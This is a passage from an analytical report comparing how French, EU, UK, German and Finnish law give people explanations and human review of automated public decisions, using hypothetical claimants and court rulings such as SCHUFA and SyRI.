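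The Council's best-known condition is that a public body can't base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the body checking and approving the revisions. The Council reasoned that the body must control the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it applied the algorithm to them.

This leaves room for machine learning, though many people read it as a ban. Developers train most models on past cases, test them and release a fixed version that doesn't learn while in use. An office that approves each new version controls the changes. The explanation is the harder condition, and a fixed model can fail the French test if nobody can explain its results. An office may know exactly which version of a neural network refused Marta and still be unable to tell her, in detail, why. In a note to the Assemblée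 nationale, the lower house of parliament, the sponsors of an amendment containing the explanation clause wrote that it would stop public bodies automating decisions with algorithms they could not explain. They named deep learning.

However, the ruling restricts only sole reliance on a model. An office can still use a model it can't explain if an official looks at the score and signs the letter. The office must still provide the four items, including the weights. Etalab (2020), then the French state's data office, told public bodies that from 1 July 2020 a solely automated decision without the required notice would be void. Assisted decisions are exempt from this sanction, the harshest available, so an office that neglects its notices is safer if an official signs.

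### Exemptions and compliance

The main exemption protects official secrets. A body can withhold information whose release would endanger national defence or public security, or hamper the detection of offences. The exemption for detecting offences can cover much of a fraud model. Small bodies have a separate exemption from the duty to publish a general explanation. Etalab put the limits at 50 staff and, for local authorities, 3,500 inhabitants.

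University admissions have their own exemption. French school leavers apply through a national platform, Parcoursup, and university panels rank the applications, sometimes with software that weights grades and other information. Under a law of 8 March 2018, a university fulfils its duties to explain if it tells applicants that they can ask for the criteria, the panel's method of examining applications and the academic reasons for its decision. The stated purpose was to keep the panels' deliberations secret. A students' union, UNEF, wanted to see the algorithms, and the dispute reached the Constitutional Council in 2020.

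The Conseil constitutionnel had to decide whether the exemption was compatible with constitutional rights (*Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020*, 2020). It accepted the exemption with the reservation that, after each admissions round, every institution must publish the criteria it used and say how far it used an algorithm to examine applications.

That is a reasonable compromise about the panels' discussions, but an odd one given the harms involved. An eighteen-year-old applicant has no right to the weights behind a refusal that can decide which profession they enter, even though someone whose housing benefit falls by ten euros has a right to the weights used in their case.

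Evidence about compliance is patchy. Forteza, then a member of parliament, asked how the national family benefits fund was carrying out its duty to put notices on its decisions. The question doesn't prove a breach, but it raises doubt, since the fund pays millions of households and notices on its letters would have been easy to see. The tax authority has a better record on general explanations. In a reply published by the Assemblée nationale, it reported releasing the source code of its main tax programs, including those for income tax and property taxes. The code helps researchers test the rules, but few taxpayers could use it to work out why their own bill went up.

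### Article 22 and the word "solely"

France also supplied an early model for the European rule. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), a 1978 French law barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that involved assessing human behaviour. The EU generalised the idea in 1995 and carried it into Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018.

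Article 22 restricts decisions that are based *solely* on automated processing and that have legal effects on a person or "similarly significantly" affect them. The condition on effects excludes very few decisions by public bodies, even when the harm is small, because any change in a person's rights is a legal effect. Refusing a social benefit counts, so the decision about Marta's 300 euros would meet this condition, just as a deportation would.

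The word "solely" in Article 22 excludes far more people. European data protection authorities said in 2017 guidelines that human involvement must be meaningful and not "a token review". Decisions therefore remain under Article 22 if an official approves two hundred scored files a day without reading them, but not if the official reads the files, even if the software influenced every decision. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that this exclusion leads many scholars to doubt the GDPR's right to an explanation.

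A solely automated decision is lawful if a contract needs it, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. The first two routes bring a right to human intervention, to give one's view and to contest the decision. Governments normally use the third, for which Article 22 requires only that the authorising law contain suitable safeguards. A government that wants to automate can therefore write most of its own safeguards. France's are fairly strong, and nothing guarantees that another country's will be. (The United Kingdom, outside the EU, replaced Article 22 with more permissive rules in February 2026.)

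In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission was abandoning a general ban and making automated decisions easier. The member states seem to have had similar doubts. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, had apparently removed the change from its first compromise text.

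The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's summary, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, describes changes on sensitive data and AI training but none to Article 22. Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament also has a position, and it had none on 25 October (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). Article 22 therefore remains in force in its original form.

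### When a score is already a decision

As people first read Article 22, a company could avoid responsibility by selling scores instead of decisions. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculated the probability that an applicant would repay a loan and sent the figure to a bank, which refused her the loan. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, the agency described its method in general terms and called the details a trade secret. It also argued that the bank had made the decision.

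The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument on 7 December 2023. It held that a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection. SCHUFA would owe no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank couldn't give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

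Governments have similar arrangements. Suppose a national agency scores benefit claims for fraud risk and sends the scores to towns, which decide whom to pay. If a town's officials depart from the score in one case out of five hundred, they are drawing strongly on it, and the agency's scoring should count as a decision, but if they depart from it in a third of cases, the scoring probably shouldn't count. The Court did not set a percentage at which scoring becomes a decision. A claimant would need the town's records of overrides to argue that it had, and those records may not exist.

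It is less clear how the ruling applies when one office both produces the score and makes the decision. *SCHUFA* involved two separate organisations, and the gap in protection the Court wanted to close is smaller when the person can put every question to the same office. Yet an official can rely just as heavily on a score from their own office, and the person is harmed as much. The more natural reading is that strong reliance should count there too, though *SCHUFA* alone doesn't settle it.

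### What a company must explain, and to whom

*SCHUFA* did not settle what an adequate explanation contains. The answer came from a dispute over a mobile phone contract costing 10 euros a month. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), the operator refused an Austrian customer, CK, because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although her credit score was good. An Austrian court found that the company had not given her "meaningful information about the logic involved", as the GDPR requires, or properly explained why it couldn't. The court responsible for enforcing that ruling then asked the Court of Justice what the company had to send her.

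In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU held that a person subject to an automated decision can require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. A complex formula does not meet this standard, nor does a detailed description of every step, because most people could not understand either. The Court suggested that a company might tell people how much different data about them would have changed the result.

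Such an explanation might tell Marta that she would have qualified if her second wage payment had arrived one day later. That would expose the mistake faster than a page of parameters, because the condition is absurd. But Pamuk distrusts explanations of this kind because they take the rule for granted. If the software had wrongly treated people from Marta's district as likely fraudsters, telling her that a different address would have helped would explain the result without showing whether the rule was justified.

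The French list is more useful than the European test for checking a rule, but less useful for understanding a result. The two are compatible because the French items must also be intelligible. A sensible office would start its letter with a sentence that meets the European test and put the French items below it.

Dun & Bradstreet also relied on trade secrets. Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal one, and the Court held that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket rule. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides whether it is a secret and how much the person can see. In its commentary *CJEU confirms "right of explanation"*, the law firm Stibbe expects that the ruling will significantly affect organisations that automate decisions about individuals.

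The procedure is slow, though. The Vienna court referred its questions in February 2022 and waited three years for the answers. CK's case was about a phone contract, but someone who can't pay the rent can't wait that long for an explanation.

### Article 86 and the decisions it reaches

The EU's AI Act of 2024 added a right for many of the people excluded by the word "solely". Under Article 86, a person can obtain from the organisation using a high-risk AI system "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the decision, and of the decision's main elements. The article applies even if an official made the final decision.

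*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) sets out other limits on the right to an explanation. The system must be among the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, other than those in point 2, which covers critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right also does not apply where EU law already provides an equivalent one, as the GDPR does for solely automated decisions.

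Annex III includes systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits, examine visa and asylum applications, or decide who gets into a school or university. It doesn't include ordinary tax assessment. The Act may also exclude simple software, since it isn't meant to cover programs that only carry out rules written by people. Marta's program, which adds up payments and compares the total with a limit, is probably not an AI system under the Act. The home-care software is harder to classify, because the 2026 amendments list "expert and knowledge-based systems" among AI technologies, and software that turns an assessor's answers into hours of care might fit that description.

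A system with a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider makes that judgement and must document it and register the system. As with Canada's impact score, an organisation that would prefer fewer duties is the first to assess the risk.

The start date is confusing because legislators postponed part of the Act. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026 but left Article 86 unchanged, so that article became applicable with most of the Act on 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the rules classifying Annex III systems as high-risk, and the duties that go with them, apply only from 2 December 2027. Until then, claimants formally have a right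 to an explanation of decisions made with high-risk systems, but no rule in operation makes a benefit system high-risk. A claimant could argue that being listed in Annex III is enough, but Article 86 requires the system to be high-risk as well as listed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also treats December 2027 as the date that matters in practice.

Many people will wait even longer for a right to an explanation. Under the text that the Council of the EU (2026) adopted, a high-risk system already in use on the December 2027 date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Public authorities must make even unchanged systems comply, but they have until 2 August 2030 to do so. A benefit office that introduces a learned model in November 2027 and leaves it unchanged could go more than two and a half years without having to give anyone an explanation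 under Article 86.

### Switches and scales

The table shows how the three rules would treat four refusals or bills, assuming that the AI Act fully applies.

| Decision | French four items | GDPR explanation | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rule program refuses Marta with no official involved | Yes, on request | Yes, on request | Probably not: too simple to be AI |
| Fixed-rule program cuts home care and an official signs | Yes, on request | Only if the signature is a formality or the official draws strongly on the result | Unclear |
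| Learned model scores a benefit claim and an official weighs the score with other evidence | Yes, unless a protected secret prevents it | Probably not | Yes |
| Learned model picks a tax return for checking and an official raises the bill | Yes, unless a protected secret prevents it | Probably not | No |

The woman who loses half her home care could suffer the worst harm of the four, but neither European law gives her a clear right to an explanation. The thresholds mention serious effects, but whether the right applies depends mostly on how the office organised the work and what sort of software it bought. She could still rely on whatever duty to give reasons her country imposes on all administrative decisions.

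An all-or-nothing right has advantages over a graded scale. A claimant can work out whether it applies to her without a 65-question assessment, and a court can enforce the result. A department cannot avoid the right by collecting mitigation points. But the right depends on a single threshold, and an office can move a decision across it by adding an official who reads just enough of each file. Canada's scale also has a threshold for individual explanations, at Level II, and above that it mainly grades human involvement.

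That division may be right, since printed reasons cost little and an official's time is expensive. But neither European law ties human involvement to the severity of the harm. Under Article 22, a person who loses a phone contract has the same claim to human intervention as a person who loses a home, provided that both decisions were solely automated and allowed on the same legal ground.

### SyRI and the case for secrecy

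Governments often resist explaining automated decisions, arguing that people will use the explanations to cheat. The Dutch government took this argument further than most with System Risk Indication (SyRI). Dutch law allowed municipalities, the tax authority and benefit agencies to combine seventeen categories of data, including work, debts, benefits and housing. Software compared the data with a risk model and flagged people as worth investigating for benefit, tax or labour-law fraud. The authorities could keep these people's names in a register for two years and had no duty to tell them. In practice, officials used the system in poorer neighbourhoods.

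Civil liberties groups, a trade union federation and two individuals sued the state over SyRI. The state refused to reveal the risk model or its indicators, because people might adapt their behaviour. It also gave the judges no information they could verify, so they couldn't tell whether SyRI was the fairly simple comparison of data the state described. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

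The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate and important aim, but objected that the system was too opaque for anyone to check. The opacity was especially serious because a model aimed at poor districts might discriminate without anyone noticing. The court found that a risk report significantly affected a person's private life, even though an investigator still had to look into the case. It did not decide whether the report was an automated decision under Article 22. The government did not appeal.

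The worry about cheating is reasonable. If a tax office checks every claim for work expenses above 2,000 euros and publishes that threshold, it will soon receive many claims just below it. The office therefore has good reason to keep the threshold secret and to check some smaller claims at random. But this reason for secrecy applies only to how the office chooses which claims to check. Once it has checked and rejected a claim, the taxpayer needs to know which receipts it disallowed and why, and the office can explain that without revealing the threshold.

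Also, knowing the rules helps people cheat only if they can change, or lie about, what the software measures. Marta could ask her employer to pay her monthly, but the office would then get her income right. In November 2023 a French digital rights group, La Quadrature du Net, published the source code of two older versions of a model that the family benefits fund used to select households for checks. Low income, unemployment and receiving minimum-income benefit all raised a household's score. People are unlikely to take a better-paid job to avoid a benefit inspection, and doing so would not be cheating. The publication mostly let people argue about whether the fund should inspect the poor more often than the well-off.

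Trade secrets are a weaker excuse for a public body than for a company, because the public body wrote the contract. It can refuse to buy software from a vendor who won't allow explanations. If it has already bought the software, the vendor gets a hearing before a judge or the data protection authority under *Dun & Bradstreet*, which should be enough to protect a formula from competitors.

Courts have accepted secrecy when it covered only part of the process and outsiders could check the rest. French universities may keep their panels' deliberations private, but they must give applicants reasons and publish their criteria afterwards. A company may withhold a formula from its customer after an independent authority has examined it. The French fraud exemption goes further, allowing an office to hide how a model works from the person it flags. But under the 2018 ruling, an office that keeps an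 algorithm secret can't use it as the sole basis for a decision. The office must pay officials to decide those cases, so more secrecy reduces the savings from the software.

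## United Kingdom: automated decisions allowed, with review on request

When the United Kingdom left the European Union, it kept the GDPR in its own law, including Article 22's restriction on solely automated decisions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Software alone may now make most decisions about people if the organisation using it provides safeguards, including human review for anyone who asks. The change isn't retroactive, as Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, so a refusal from January 2026 still falls under the old article.

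### What the new articles require

Article 22A keeps the old threshold of a legal or similarly significant effect. It treats a decision as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act doesn't define "meaningful" and only requires people applying the test to consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling (using software to evaluate or predict something about a person).

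Article 22D lets a minister fill that gap by making regulations, with Parliament's approval, on whether a particular kind of case has meaningful human involvement. Regulations can also strengthen the safeguards, by adding to them or ruling out inadequate ways of providing them, but cannot amend the article that contains them. A government that wanted to weaken protection would therefore find it easier to change which decisions count as solely automated than to reduce the safeguards.

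Article 22B keeps tighter rules for sensitive data. Software can make a decision alone using such data only if the person explicitly consents, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. A disability benefit nearly always depends on health data, so an office that wants to automate it still needs a law that requires or authorises the decision. An office paying a rent benefit based on income usually doesn't need such a law, though it must still have an ordinary legal basis for using the data.

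For every other significant decision that software makes alone, as well as for the sensitive ones that Article 22B permits, Article 22C requires the organisation to:

- give the person information about the decision;
- let them make representations, which means putting their side of the case;
- let them obtain human intervention;
- let them contest the decision.

The article doesn't specify how much information people should get. In March 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the data protection regulator, addressed this in draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM). The guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), calls for an explanation of the person's own case, including the factors that contributed to the result, rather than a repeat of the general privacy notice. In France a person has to ask for such an explanation. Under the draft, the human reviewer should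 have authority to change the decision, and should see the original data and consider any new evidence. The organisation must respond within a month, or within three if the request is complex.

Three months is too long a wait for the woman whose home care the software halved, and Article 22C doesn't require anyone to restore her hours in the meantime. Like the old Article 22, it doesn't distinguish between more and less severe harms.

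Marta might not get these protections. The ICO's draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) says that software may not be making a decision if it only applies a simple rule set by a person, such as a shop's system that rejects certain payment cards. An office could argue that whoever set the income limit had already decided Marta's case. But the same draft lists refusing a benefit as a legal effect, and the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) says that even fairly simple systems can be covered. The final guidance should settle this, because fixed-rule programs can refuse many people.

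### The same refusal with a signature

Suppose Owen, a self-employed plasterer, asks his council for help with his rent. A machine-learning model compares his claim with past ones and gives it a fraud risk of 87 out of 100, mainly because his earnings are irregular and he has moved three times in two years. The software refuses every claim that scores above 80, and no official sees his file. Article 22C clearly applies. On the ICO's reading, the council has to tell Owen that his irregular earnings and his moves counted against him. He can then explain that customers pay him by the job, and an official has to look at the evidence.

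Suppose the software instead sends the score to an official, whose screen shows Owen's name, a claim number and the words "87, high risk". She can accept or refuse the claim, and she refuses it, as she does nearly every claim scored above 80. Owen gets the same letter on the same day. The council calls its software decision support, treats the refusal as outside Article 22C, and tells him nothing about the score.

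The council is probably wrong about the law. The ICO's draft requires the person involved to review the decision in time to affect it, to be able to influence and change it, to understand the system's limits, and to consider the data behind it. Owen's official never saw the data. The draft also rejects occasional spot checks, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The Act's wording also supports this reading. For the intelligence services, it treats a decision as entirely automated only if a human has no opportunity to "accept, reject or influence" it. Parliament chose a different test for councils, so merely giving an official that opportunity shouldn't be enough to meet it.

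But Owen could make this argument only if he knew what was on the official's screen. Although most British benefits carry a right of appeal to a tribunal, regardless of how the office reached its decision, he can't challenge a score he doesn't know about.

An applicant loses the Article 22C safeguards if the official reviews his case properly. Suppose she opens his file, reads his bank statements for ten minutes, finds the evidence evenly balanced and lets his score of 87 tip her towards refusal. Her involvement is meaningful on any ordinary reading, so Article 22C doesn't apply, even though she would have paid him without the score. In *SCHUFA*, the EU's Court of Justice treated a score as a decision when its recipient draws strongly on it, but the ruling came after Britain had left the EU and doesn't bind British courts.

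### What the official should know about the software

An older duty may help Owen here. Huq argued in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (2 December 2026) that the general law on public decisions already requires officials to find out whether the software they rely on is any good.

The duty comes from *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside* (1977). A newly elected council wanted to keep its selective grammar schools, which its predecessor had agreed to replace. It had little time to choose the pupils, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The minister thought the council's plan unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the earlier scheme. Lord Diplock, one of the judges, examined whether the minister had asked himself the right question and had taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew about the threat, but hadn't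 established whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without the teachers' help.

Huq would apply the same reasoning to assisted decisions. If AI materially influences a decision, the authority should inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. The extent of this inquiry would depend on the statute and on how heavily the authority relies on the system.

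In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 claims are fraudulent, and the model flags 16 of them along with 98 of the 980 honest ones. About six in seven of the 114 flagged claims are therefore honest. An official who doesn't know this may take "high risk" to mean that Owen is probably lying, when he is probably telling the truth. It's hard to see how a council could rationally refuse him because of the flag without first finding out what share of flagged claims are honest.

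Owen may have an even better argument under Lord Diplock's first question. His legal entitlement to help depends on his income and rent, but the score measures how closely his claim resembles past claims that the council judged fraudulent.

In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), however, the High Court held that the authority decides what to investigate, and that judges will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough to decide. In a textbook on administrative law that Huq discusses, Craig doubts that this standard is demanding enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where important rights are at risk. Huq replies that the existing standard is adequate, because once an authority relies substantially on a system, the system's reliability becomes central to whether the decision is rational.

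Craig's doubt seems justified. The invented model gets 898 of the 1,000 claims right, so a vendor could truthfully advertise it as 90 percent accurate. If a council asked only for this figure, a judge might well accept that as a sufficient inquiry, even though the council wouldn't know that most of the people the model flags are honest. Under a stricter standard, the judge could ask why the council hadn't found this out.

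Even a generous version of the duty would give Owen only part of what Article 22C gives someone refused by software alone. He would have to discover that the council used a model, find a lawyer and go to court, normally within three months. If he won, the court would usually send the decision back to the council, which could test its model properly and refuse him again. Nobody would have to explain the score of 87 to him. The duty is more useful to everyone else the model scores, because a council that has to justify its software in one case has a reason to test it for every case.

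### The incentive to add a signature

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, says in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that the government's approach to AI has focused on economic growth. More automation could also make public services faster and more consistent and improve fraud detection, according to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects. The new rules make the most difference to bodies that had no statute authorising them to automate, since they no longer need one unless they use sensitive data.

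Silkie Carlo, director of the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, told a parliamentary committee in November 2025 that the government's commercial outlook and the Act had "decimated people's protections against automated decision-making", Computer Weekly reported. Another criticism is that the Act rewards token human involvement, because an office can avoid all four safeguards by convincing everyone that its officials are meaningfully involved.

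That incentive existed before the Act. Under the old Article 22, adding an official could exempt an office from a near-ban on automated decisions. Now it exempts the office only from having to explain and review its decisions, so an office that wants to automate has less reason to pretend that somebody is reading the files. The people affected may therefore be better off with open automation under Article 22C than with an official's signature and no safeguards, provided that the reviews are real.

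Some evidence suggests that organisations misjudge how much their staff are involved in automated decisions. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* reports that the ICO spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* explains that many employers called their tools decision support when there was often no meaningful human involvement. These findings don't show how often public bodies do the same, but they undermine part of the ICO's impact assessment. The assessment reports that only 1 percent of UK businesses handling digitised personal data said they used automated decision-making in 2024, and it infers from labels such as "decision support" that many other systems retain some human involvement. If those labels are as unreliable elsewhere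 as they were in recruitment, the true figure is higher than 1 percent.

Accurate labels wouldn't ensure that human involvement is reliable. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unequal Uncertainty* that British law treats meaningful human involvement as a primary safeguard, but that a growing body of research casts doubt on its reliability when officials lack training, time or information.

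Organisations also lack final guidance on what "meaningful" requires. The ICO published its drafts on 31 March 2026, almost two months after the law took effect, and planned to follow them with a statutory code of practice. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2026). Its report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (Information Commission, 2026), dated 13 November, still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

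In September the Joint Committee called the law on AI "patchy and confused", warned that some people harmed by AI would have no redress, and asked for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. The government had two months to respond. According to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, it made no commitments by the deadline.

### Universal Credit and £1.6 billion

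The distinction between solely automated and assisted decisions matters greatly for Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays the benefit, uses algorithmic systems to look for fraud. The ICO's impact assessment cites the department's estimate that these systems could save £1.6 billion by 2030–31. The estimate doesn't show how many honest claimants would face questions or delays.

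If a score only puts a claim in a queue and an official then examines it properly, any refusal is an assisted decision and Article 22C doesn't apply. If the software also stops the payment while the claim waits, the stop may itself be a solely automated decision. In its draft, the ICO accepts that automatically freezing a bank account on suspicion of fraud can be significant, and a missed benefit payment would harm a claimant with no savings at least as much. The department's duties would then depend on whether it regarded the stop as a decision or as an administrative step before one.

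Claimants can get a general explanation of some of these tools. Central government departments and their agencies must publish details of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public, even if an official makes the decision. The register had more than 100 entries by November 2025, including tools for Universal Credit risk scoring. This duty covers assisted decisions that fall outside Article 22C, but claimants can't learn from a register entry why the software picked out their claim.

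Cost is a weak reason for leaving such claimants without an individual explanation. If the department flagged 500,000 claims by 2030–31, and an explanation with a review on request cost an average of £40 per claim (both figures are invented), the total would be £20 million, or 1.25 percent of the forecast savings.

The department could more reasonably object that explanations would help fraudsters. The Act already addresses this problem for the police, who can withhold the four safeguards where necessary to protect the detection of crime, among other reasons. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement, whether or not the person asks. A benefit office could follow the same rule for assisted decisions by having a second official re-examine each refusal of a flagged claim without seeing the score.

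## Germany and Finland: automation limited to cases that need no judgement

German and Finnish law sort cases before software decides any of them. Software may decide a case alone if it takes only arithmetic and clear rules, but an official must decide any case that requires weighing the facts. Canada's directive mostly doesn't cover programs that only calculate, whereas Finland closely regulates them and allows almost no other programs to decide cases alone. A decision that needs no judgement should be easy to explain, so Germany and Finland don't need an impact score to determine how much explanation to give.

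### One tax return

Jonas, a hypothetical warehouse worker in Leipzig, files his income tax return online and claims deductions for his commute, union dues and a desk. His employer has already reported his wages to the tax office. Under section 150(7) of the Fiscal Code, Germany's law on tax procedure, the reported figures count as his own statements unless he enters different ones.

Section 155(4) of the Federal Ministry of Finance's *Fiscal Code of Germany* lets the office assess his tax entirely by software unless there is reason for an official to handle the case. The law leaves no discretion over the amount. The software multiplies kilometres by a rate, subtracts the result, and applies the tax scale.

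Before that, the return passes through a risk management system, a set of automated filters that look for entries worth checking. Section 88(5) sets minimum requirements for it:

- it must pick enough returns at random for a full check by an official;
- officials must examine whatever the filters flag;
- officials must be able to pick out returns themselves;
- the authorities must regularly test whether the system does its job.

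An official checks the desk if the filters flag it, and the whole return if Jonas is selected at random. Random selection matters because filters can find only the errors they were designed to find, and a random sample shows what they miss.

If nothing flags or selects Jonas's return, he gets his assessment without any official reading the return. This happened with 12.9 percent of income tax assessments in 2022, 14.3 percent in 2023 and 16.7 percent in 2024, according to the Bundesregierung's *Entwicklungen beim Steuervollzug 2024* (2025), the federal government's answer to parliamentary questions. Five out of six cases still reached an official, although taxpayers filed 81.1 percent of income tax returns electronically.

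The savings so far look modest. Berlin's finance department (Senatsverwaltung für Finanzen) says in *Wie holen wir die mehr als 800 Millionen Euro echte Steuerschulden rein* (2025) that the 2016 reform was meant to make up for increasingly scarce staff. Germany's tax offices had 6,869 unfilled posts in 2024, only slightly fewer than in 2022. Even before the reform, officials spent little time on each return. Kube's *Steuer 4.0* (2021) notes that they often have less than 20 minutes to check an employee's return.

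### The secret part

The Fiscal Code forbids the authorities to publish details of the filters if that could endanger equal and lawful taxation. This is the gaming objection from the SyRI case, but secrecy does less harm here because the filters only select which returns an official looks at. The rules that determine the tax are in published statutes, so Jonas can work out his own bill without knowing anything about the filters.

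But nobody outside the tax administration can tell what the filters check. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2026), parliament's research service, point out that tax offices must investigate the facts that favour a taxpayer as well as those that don't. A filter built to protect revenue would flag a return that exaggerates a commute but pass one that leaves out a commuting deduction the taxpayer forgot to claim. Both errors produce the wrong tax, and secrecy makes it hard to find out whether the system treats them alike.

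Accounts also differ on whether the filters use learned models. *State of use of AI tax systems*, from the University of Antwerp's research project on AI in taxation, describes German assessment as automated with machine learning. The government of Baden-Württemberg told the state's parliament that no AI application triggers automated processing there, and put the fully automated share at 18 percent for 2025. The government's answer is the better evidence for that state because the government runs the system, but it doesn't show what the other fifteen states do.

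### A text field that summons an official

Jonas can also take his return out of full automation. Section 150(7) requires the form to have a place for anything that the taxpayer thinks an official should look at. Zumwinkel, Lattmann and Freys, in *Steuerfalle Freitextfeld*, describe this free-text field as the exception to a procedure in which officials check returns only for a particular reason. Under section 155(4), using the field is such a reason. Suppose Jonas has paid for a welding course and isn't sure it counts as a work expense. If he writes two sentences about it in the field, an official has to deal with them before the office settles his tax.

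In Britain, Article 22C lets people obtain human intervention only after the software has decided. The German field brings in a human before the decision, when there is no mistake to undo and no money to recover. Jonas can use it without showing that his case is unusual or serious.

The field also takes fairly little staff time. If 5 percent (an invented figure) of the people behind 100,000 automated returns used it, and each case took an official 20 minutes, the extra work would come to about 1,700 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. The workload would rise sharply if tax advisers started filling in the field by habit, which may be why no one advertises it as a right to human review.

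The weakness is that taxpayers have to know in advance that something about their case doesn't fit the form. Marta, who received two four-weekly wage payments in one month, had no reason to think her paydays mattered until she was refused. Having an official review her case after the decision would help her much more than having one review it beforehand.

After the decision, Jonas has a month to object, free of charge, and if he does, the office must re-examine the whole case. The decision itself may give him little explanation, because German law has long allowed offices to leave reasons out of automated decisions when the circumstances don't call for them. This does no harm when the assessment simply follows the tax return, but an office that refuses somebody a benefit should explain why.

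### Section 35a and Bavaria

Outside tax and social benefits, the general rule is section 35a of Germany's federal Administrative Procedure Act. It permits a fully automated decision only if a legal provision allows automation for that kind of decision and the law leaves the authority neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion is a choice about what to do once the facts are clear, such as whether to order an owner to repair an unsafe wall or close the building. A margin of assessment is room to judge whether a vague condition is met, such as whether a candidate is suitable for a post.

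Kube lists section 35a with the tax rule and a parallel rule for social benefits, and attributes the whole 2016 reform to tax. Like the tax rule, the social benefits rule has no express ban on automating discretionary decisions. Its only condition for automation is that there is no reason for an official to handle the case. A refusal like Marta's would come under this rule in Germany.

Section 35a restricts only decisions that software makes alone. The federal digital ministry (BMDS, 2026) describes AI modules that check permit applications for completeness, assess them against the law and draft the decision, while officials make the final decision. Whether anyone exercises judgement in these assisted decisions depends on how carefully the official reads the draft.

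Bavaria's parliament has gone further and passed a law that lets AI make discretionary decisions, in principle in every kind of administrative procedure, the Bayerische Staatszeitung reported. Florian Herrmann, the minister responsible, said the most sensible places to start were grants, public procurement, the admission of traders to markets and simple building permits. He argued that people also make decisions that fail in court. The Green politician Johannes Becher called the law a blank cheque without limits or the transparency citizens need. Horst Arnold, a Social Democrat, predicted a flood of lawsuits.

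Herrmann's examples are more convincing than his law, because the law's general permission also covers decisions with much worse consequences. An applicant who loses a pitch at a Christmas market has lost some income and can sue, and a quick answer may be more useful to her than a careful one that comes after the market has closed. The criticism about transparency also has a legal basis, because Article 22 of the GDPR requires a law that authorises solely automated decisions to contain suitable safeguards.

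The federal government has not followed Bavaria so far. Its January 2026 bill to amend the Administrative Procedure Act leaves section 35a unchanged (Bundesregierung, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes für den Bürokratierückbau im Bereich des Bundesministeriums des Innern*, 2026). Austria's lower house voted in September 2026 to create a general legal basis for fully automated decisions, according to APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026).

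### Why Finland had to legislate

Finland's tax administration and Kela, the agency that pays social benefits, automated decisions for years without a general law governing the practice. The Parliamentary Ombudsman, who supervises the legality of government, found in 2019 that the tax administration's automation lacked a sufficient legal basis. The Chancellor of Justice, who has a similar supervisory role, reached the same conclusion about Kela in 2021. Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee, which checks bills against the constitution, demanded general legislation.

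*Julkisen hallinnon automaattisen päätöksenteon lainsäädäntö*, a presentation by two ministry officials (Vainio and Helin, 2023), lists the constitutional requirements that apply to automated decisions. Public power must be based on law, people have a right to good administration and legal protection, and official business must be open. Officials are also personally liable for what they do in office. This last requirement is difficult to apply to software. An official who unlawfully stops a pension can face criminal charges, but if a program stops it, someone must first establish whose act it was.

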